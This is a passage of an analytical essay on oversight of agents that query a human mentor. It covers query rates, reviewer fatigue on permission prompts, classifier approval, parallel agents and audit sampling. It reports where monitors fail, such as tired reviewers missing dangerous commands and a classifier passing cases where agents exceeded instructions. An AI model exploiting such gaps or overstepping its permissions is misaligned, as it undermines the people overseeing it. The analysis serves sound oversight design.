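An agent can lose less time by working on other parts of the task while it waits for an answer. It can also keep looking for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it finds it. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier. The agents in the theorems can't keep working while they wait, because each query is about the next action and nothing happens until the mentor chooses one.

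Sharing a mentor adds a limit that the break-even rule doesn't include. A person who needs eight minutes per query can answer 7.5 queries an hour. Five agents that each take one step a minute take 300 steps an hour, so the person can keep up only if the agents query on at most 2.5% of their steps. Above that rate, queries pile up or agents stand idle, even though each agent alone would be worth having at any query rate below 20%.

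The order in which the person answers questions also matters. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone is always optimal, because the best order depends on all the waiting questions. They propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum and 18–31% lower than the cost of common rules for when to ask. These results assume that the person's answers are always correct.

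People also find it tiring to keep track of several AI systems. Big Medium's *When Using AI Leads to Brain Fry* summarises a workplace study in which productivity rose as employees went from one AI tool to three, but dipped when they used more.

### What if the mentor is tired?

To measure how well people check permission requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

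The study has clear weaknesses as a guide to real work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that lets a classifier make most of these decisions instead of the user. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% occurred among the same kind of tester under the same conditions, so it is useful evidence that checking gets worse with volume.

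A mentor-querying agent asks for help most often when it knows least. On the $t^{-1/3}$ schedule, the fiftieth query comes around step 200. If the mentor's judgment declines as quickly as the testers' did, the agent will learn most of what it knows from a mentor who is no longer paying much attention.

We can calculate how much less the agent would learn from each approval. Suppose the agent thinks a kind of command is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The mentor always approves safe commands but rejects only some dangerous ones. The agent keeps asking until it believes the odds are 100 to 1 that this kind of command is safe.

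| Share of dangerous commands the mentor catches | Approvals the agent needs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 17% | 25 |
| 13.6% | 32 |
| 5% | 90 |

The table assumes that the mentor judges each request afresh, which a person clicking out of habit does not do. It also assumes that the agent knows how often the mentor misses a danger. If the agent instead treats every approval as proof of safety, as Kosoy's agent treats the mentor's actions, it stops asking after one mistaken approval and may repeat the dangerous command indefinitely. More frequent queries would then make the agent less safe, because they tire the mentor, who misses more dangers as a result.

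*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds similar problems outside the laboratory. In 105 of the 290 reports it analyses about agents and users' files, the user's review was part of the problem. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request told the user too little, for example by showing a short command that ran a much longer script. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

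One way to avoid fatigue is to replace the human mentor with a classifier. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw, and its performance did not decline during a session. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions, a version of the classifier let 17% through. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully.

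The other answer is to ask people less often, and about more important actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day to review with one that sends five hundred. The second may be less safe, because its routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would stay below the 2.9% break-even rate even if every query delayed it by an hour. But it would first have to recognise them, and Anthropic's estimate itself depends on Claude's reading of each action.

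## How long is a real deployment, and can its operator tell when the costly phase is over?

An agent that acts once every ten seconds, day and night, takes about 1.6 million steps in 180 days. By then, the benefit of running an agent on the $t^{-1/3}$ query schedule has long since outweighed the burden of its queries, but the performance bound that Ebtekar and Cohen proved remains vacuous until about $7 \times 10^{13}$ steps, even in the easier setting. Many deployments have fewer steps. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week, which gives about 185,000 steps in 180 days at the same pace.

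A company that runs many agents collects steps much faster. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. At one action every ten seconds, they would take about $5 \times 10^{10}$ steps in 180 days. The real number is probably lower, because Anthropic's monitor analysed a little over a billion agent decisions that month, about one per agent every 80 seconds.

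| Deployment of 180 days | Steps | Average query rate on the $t^{-1/3}$ schedule, if all steps form one history |
|---|---|---|
| One Claude Code user, 20 hours a week | 185,000 | 2.6% |
| One agent, day and night | 1.6 million | 1.3% |
| 30,000 agents, one decision every 80 seconds | $6 \times 10^9$ | 0.08% |
| 30,000 agents, one action every ten seconds | $5 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.04% |

### Why 30,000 agents don't learn 30,000 times as fast

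The condition in the last column matters. The theorems describe one agent with one continuous history, which sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. If 30,000 agents each keep their own history, each goes through its own transient phase. One agent on the schedule makes about 20,000 queries in 180 days, so 30,000 of them make about 600 million. A single agent that took all $5 \times 10^{10}$ steps in a row would make only 19 million. For $n$ agents with $T$ steps each, the ratio is

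$$\frac{n\,T^{2/3}}{(nT)^{2/3}} = n^{1/3} \approx 31.$$

If each query takes eight minutes, the separate agents would need about 56,000 people answering questions for eight hours every day, compared with about 1,800 for the single agent.

A shared memory helps only once there is something in it. On the first step, all the agents act on the same beliefs, so up to 30,000 may ask the same question when one answer would have been enough. If they wrongly favour a harmful action, all 30,000 may take it before any of them sees the result. The operator could make them take turns. But if each result takes ten seconds to arrive, each agent would act once every three and a half days, and the whole pool would take 1.6 million steps, the same number as one agent acting alone.

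Treating the pool as one agent doesn't avoid this. Each of its actions would combine 30,000 smaller actions, so it too would take only 1.6 million steps. With two choices per agent, the number of possible combinations has about 9,000 digits. A more practical compromise is to let a few agents start early and share their records with the others, which limits how many agents can make the first mistakes.

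The risks also add up across agents. In Plaut and colleagues' example with one-number inputs, the extra chance of catastrophe over a million steps was at most 3.2%. For 30,000 such agents, that limit allows 960 extra catastrophes on average. To keep the chance of even one below 1%, the operator would need a limit of about one in three million for each agent.

### What does the next model inherit?

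Six months is also about as long as some models stay in products such as ChatGPT. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, according to Elbalad News' *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026). It is due to leave ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex on 14 October, 174 days later. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that developers can still use it through OpenAI's API, so some operators can delay switching models. Such retirements aren't unusual, since OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that the GPT-5.1 models left ChatGPT in March.

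If the successor inherits nothing, the transient phase starts again. An agent on the $t^{-1/3}$ schedule that restarts every 174 days averages a query rate of 1.3%, however many years the operator runs the service.

A log of past queries can save the mentor much of this time. The travel agency imitator changes its weights only when it queries, so a log of its 487 queries contains everything it learned. A successor with the same list of models could replay the log and reach the same weights without querying the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's agent also learns about the world between queries, so its successor would need the full history.

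The log is less useful to a successor of a different kind, because it covers the cases that the old agent was unsure about, and the new agent may be unsure about others. Learned weights are even harder to pass on, because a neural network with a different design can't use them.

In current products, some of what carries over from one model to the next is text. According to OpenAI's *Legacy model access for Enterprise and Edu users*, conversations that used GPT-4.5, which left ChatGPT on 26 June 2026, can continue with GPT-5.5. Elbalad News reports that OpenAI will move conversations to its new default model in October. A conversation could therefore be on its third model within four months. The new model can read what the user told earlier models in that conversation, but may draw different conclusions from it. Developers also have to update any custom agents, scheduled tasks and scripts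 that call GPT-5.5 by name.

An empty history has one safety advantage. Once a mentor has caused a disaster, Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee may no longer rule out the agent, or a successor that inherits its record, repeating it. An agent with an empty history treats the disaster as new and, if $L$ is large enough, won't cause it before the mentor does so again.

### What happens when the task changes?

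The general theorems allow the world to change, but only if a world-model on the agent's list gives the changes their correct probabilities. They also require the mentor's choices to depend only on the history that the agent sees. A new user whose wishes nobody has written down breaks this condition.

Suppose the task changes every $M$ steps, and the agent needs $q$ queries to relearn it each time. If the agent also made $Q_0$ queries when it first started, its query rate after $T$ steps is about

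$$\frac{Q_0}{T} + \frac{q}{M}.$$

Only the first term fades. In the travel agency, learning one client's preferences took about 140 queries. If an agent that acts every ten seconds gets one new client a day, its query rate settles near 1.6%. With a new client every hour, the rate is about 39%, which is above the 20% break-even rate in the earlier example. To stay below 20%, the agent needs more than 700 steps, or about two hours, between new clients.

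The number of queries per change may fall if new tasks resemble old ones, or if the agent learns how its tasks tend to vary. But if only the user knows what has changed, the query rate can't fall below $1/M$.

Lost reward also has a floor. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among $K$ slot machines, called arms, whose average payoffs it doesn't know. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, restate a known result: for every strategy, some problem with payoffs between 0 and 1 causes a regret of at least $\sqrt{KM}/20$ over $M$ steps, provided $M$ is at least $K$. If an equally hard new problem arrives every $M$ steps and the old ones give no clue to it, these losses add up, and the average loss per step is at least

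$$\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{\frac{K}{M}}.$$

With ten arms and a change every 10,000 steps, the floor on lost reward is 0.16% of the maximum. Over 1.6 million steps, that is a loss of about 2,500 units, compared with about 200 if the problem never changed. These learners have no mentor. A mentor who knows the best arm could show it in a single query after each change, but would have to be available to answer.

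The agent also has to notice when something has changed, and the features that make its queries vanish make this harder. The imitator in the two-model example never queries again once it has dropped the wrong model, so if its mentor then changes her habits, it goes on copying the old ones forever. An agent that asks with probability $t^{-1/3}$ keeps asking, but less and less often. If it needs 140 queries to relearn a task, relearning takes about 14,000 steps after a change at step one million, and about 140,000 after a change at step one billion.

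The Golden Handcuffs agent does better when a change is visible, such as the first error message from a new tool, which is an event with a short description. If $L$ is large enough to cover that event, the mentor takes over when it occurs and, as Ebtekar and Cohen point out, can shut the agent down. But each such change raises their limit on the number of safety deferrals. A change that takes 20 bits to describe raises it by about 1,400 when $L = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. With one such change every 10,000 steps, the limit would allow deferrals on up to 14% of steps. If a user quietly changes his mind, nothing new appears in the history, so nothing triggers a deferral.

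An operator can guard against this by setting a fixed minimum query rate, but then the query rate no longer goes to zero. With a minimum of 1%, the agent makes 140 queries in about 14,000 steps, no matter how long it has been running.

### An agent can be good long before anyone can prove it

Even if nothing changes, it is hard for the operator to tell when the transient phase has ended. The operator can count queries but can't measure how far the agent falls short of the mentor, because nobody knows what the mentor would have earned on the steps the agent took alone.

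A similar problem arises in active learning, where a learner sees many unlabelled examples and chooses which ones a person should label, much as an agent chooses when to query. *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* (Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan, 2010) distinguishes two ways to count the labels the learner needs. The true sample complexity is the number of labels after which the learner's error rate is, with high probability, at most $\varepsilon$. The verifiable sample complexity is the number after which the learner can also give a valid upper limit of at most $\varepsilon$ on its own error rate.

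Their main example is a rule that gives one answer inside an interval and another outside it. Suppose every request has a risk score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. The mentor rejects requests whose scores fall in one particular interval, which may be empty, and approves the rest. The learner approves everything until it sees a rejection.

If the interval is 0.1 wide, the learner needs labels for about ten random requests to find one that is rejected. It can then locate each end of the interval by repeatedly halving the range where that end may lie. About 11 more labels per end bring the total error rate below 0.1%, for a total of a little over 30 labels.

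If the interval is empty, the learner has the right rule before it asks for any labels. But a rejected strip of width 0.001 could lie in any of a thousand places, and proving that the error rate is below 0.1% requires checking a fixed share of them, which takes at least hundreds of labels.

This matters for agents that query when their models disagree. Balcan and colleagues describe an early method by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner that asks for a label only when two rules that fit all the evidence give different answers. If the interval is empty, this method asks about every new score, because a tiny interval could always lie between the scores already checked. The operator sees a query rate of 100% even though the learner was right all along. An operator therefore can't conclude from a high query rate that the agent is still bad at its task.

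Balcan and colleagues prove that this gap is common. For any class of rules with a finite VC dimension, an active learner's true sample complexity grows more slowly than $1/\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, while its verifiable sample complexity is often proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. In many natural problems, including this one, the true sample complexity grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. When a learner gets randomly chosen examples instead, the two complexities usually differ by at most a constant factor.

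An operator can't simply rely on the smaller number, because it contains a constant that depends on the true rule. In the example, that constant is roughly one divided by the width of the interval, which the operator doesn't know, so this guarantee also doesn't tell the operator when the costly phase will end. A follow-up paper, *Activized Learning* (2011), confirms that the discouraging results no longer hold if the learner doesn't have to verify its own accuracy. But it also points out that the method in the original proof depends strongly on how the inputs are distributed, which an operator may not know either.

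### A slow start and a failure look alike

Early in a deployment, the operator can't tell from performance data whether the costly phase is over. Garivier and colleagues show that regret in bandit problems goes through three phases. At first the agent uses all the arms about equally, and regret grows almost linearly. In the transition phase, the agent begins to tell the arms apart. Regret doesn't slow to the logarithmic growth given by the classic theorems until the last phase.

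The first phase has an explicit minimum length. Take any strategy that uses the best arm at least as often as random choice would, whatever the problem. Let $\mathcal{K}$ measure, in nats per pull, how hard it is to distinguish a worse arm from one slightly better than the best. Then, on average, the agent pulls the worse arm at least $T/(2K)$ times as long as

$$T \le \frac{1}{8\,\mathcal{K}}.$$

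If one of two arms pays out 50% of the time and the other 51%, $\mathcal{K}$ is about 0.0002, and the phase lasts at least 625 steps. During the phase, the agent pulls the worse arm at least a quarter of the time. The phase's minimum length grows with the inverse square of the difference between the payout rates. If the better arm pays out 50.02% of the time, the phase lasts at least 1.56 million steps, which is the entire 180-day deployment. The guaranteed loss is then only about 78 units of reward, because the arms are so similar.

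During this phase, a learner that will eventually succeed may look just like one that will never improve, because both have a constant loss per step. An operator who gives up after 600 steps may discard a good agent, but at that point has no evidence that waiting will help.

Garivier and colleagues say that the last phase is often out of reach in applications, especially with many arms. They ran Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, on six arms that give a reward between 0.5% and 5% of the time. Its regret grew linearly at first. They also show that the regret of some methods stays well below the classic "lower bound" for as long as anyone can run the experiment, because that bound holds only in the limit. A limit theorem can therefore overstate the regret of a finite run as well as understate it.

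These results apply to learners whose only information is their own rewards. A mentor can shorten the first phase by choosing the better arm, but only if the mentor can tell 50% from 51%.

### What does a falling query rate show?

A falling query rate means that the agent takes up less of the mentor's time, but not that it does well on the steps where it doesn't query. On a fixed, decreasing schedule, the rate falls even if the agent has learned nothing. An agent that queries when its models disagree also stops querying when they share a mistake.

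If an agent queries whenever its models disagree, a lack of queries can still be strong evidence that its models are right about the steps it takes alone. This holds only if the true model is still among them, since any model that agrees with the true one on a step is also right about that step. Query counts can't confirm that the true model is there, so the operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

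Random checks provide it. Balcan and colleagues note that labels for randomly chosen examples are always enough to verify a learner, at a cost of roughly $1/\varepsilon$ labels. An operator can do the same by picking steps at random and asking the mentor to choose an action without seeing the agent's choice. Suppose the mentor and the agent agree on all $n$ steps. If they really disagreed at a rate of $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit:

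$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 checks without a disagreement, the operator can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below about 1%. If there are three disagreements in the 300 checks, the upper bound is about 2.6%.

| Disagreement rate to rule out | Checks needed if all agree | Mentor's time at eight minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4 hours |
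| 1% | 300 | 40 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 400 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 4,000 hours |
| one in a million | 3 million | 400,000 hours |

The last row needs more checks than the agent takes steps in 180 days, so no audit of a single agent can rule out a rate of one in a million during that time. Even a rate of 1% allows about 15,600 disagreements over the deployment. Some of these will be harmless, since two actions can be equally good, and an agent that has become better than its mentor should sometimes disagree. The mentor still has to judge how serious each disagreement is.

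Rare, serious actions need a separate sample. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its public API, 300 random checks will include only two or three of them. An operator who can recognise irreversible actions could instead check a random 300 of those. If all 300 match the mentor's choice, probably no more than about 120 of the deployment's 12,400 irreversible actions differ from it.

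The operator can gather evidence with less effort by withholding some of the mentor's decisions from the agent and later testing its predictions against them. These decisions give the same kind of limit if they come from random checks, but those from the agent's own queries cover only cases it was unsure about, so they give no evidence about confident mistakes. Held-out decisions are particularly useful when the operator is about to replace a model, because the operator can test the successor on them without asking the mentor again. But they won't cover every situation the successor reaches, because it will act differently from the old agent.

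The 95% limit also holds only if the operator planned a single test. If an operator tests every week for 26 weeks and stops at the first good result, the chance of being misled can be well above 5%. Dividing the 5% among the 26 tests keeps the overall chance to at most 5%, but each test then needs about 625 checks instead of 300 to rule out a rate of 1%.

The limit also depends on the mentor's attention. In a blind check, the mentor can't just approve what the agent proposes. If the mentor instead reviews the agent's actions and notices only 17% of the mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, the upper limit on the agent's mistake rate is about 6% after 300 reviews that find no mistakes.

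Running agents in parallel reduces the number of audit checks needed per agent, although it makes learning less efficient. If 30,000 agents run the same model, 300 checks spread at random over all their steps bound the pool's average error rate. But error rates may differ between agents, and an average of 1% could mean that 300 of them are wrong on every step.

Anthropic's monitoring shows why the choice of sample matters. Mint reports that an automatic monitor screens every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to humans. Reviewing those 50 cases is a sensible way to find the worst problems, but it can't show how often both systems miss something. If people also read 50 randomly chosen transcripts a week and found no missed problems in the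 300 they had read after six weeks, the operator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of transcripts contained one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor metrics like these, and they could draw such a sample.

Audit evidence also becomes outdated when the task changes, because the earlier checks were made on the old task. Suppose the task changes every 10,000 steps, relearning it takes 140 queries, and establishing a new 1% limit takes 300 checks. The agent then needs the mentor on about 4.4% of steps for as long as it runs, and more than two thirds of those steps are checks that it has relearned the task.
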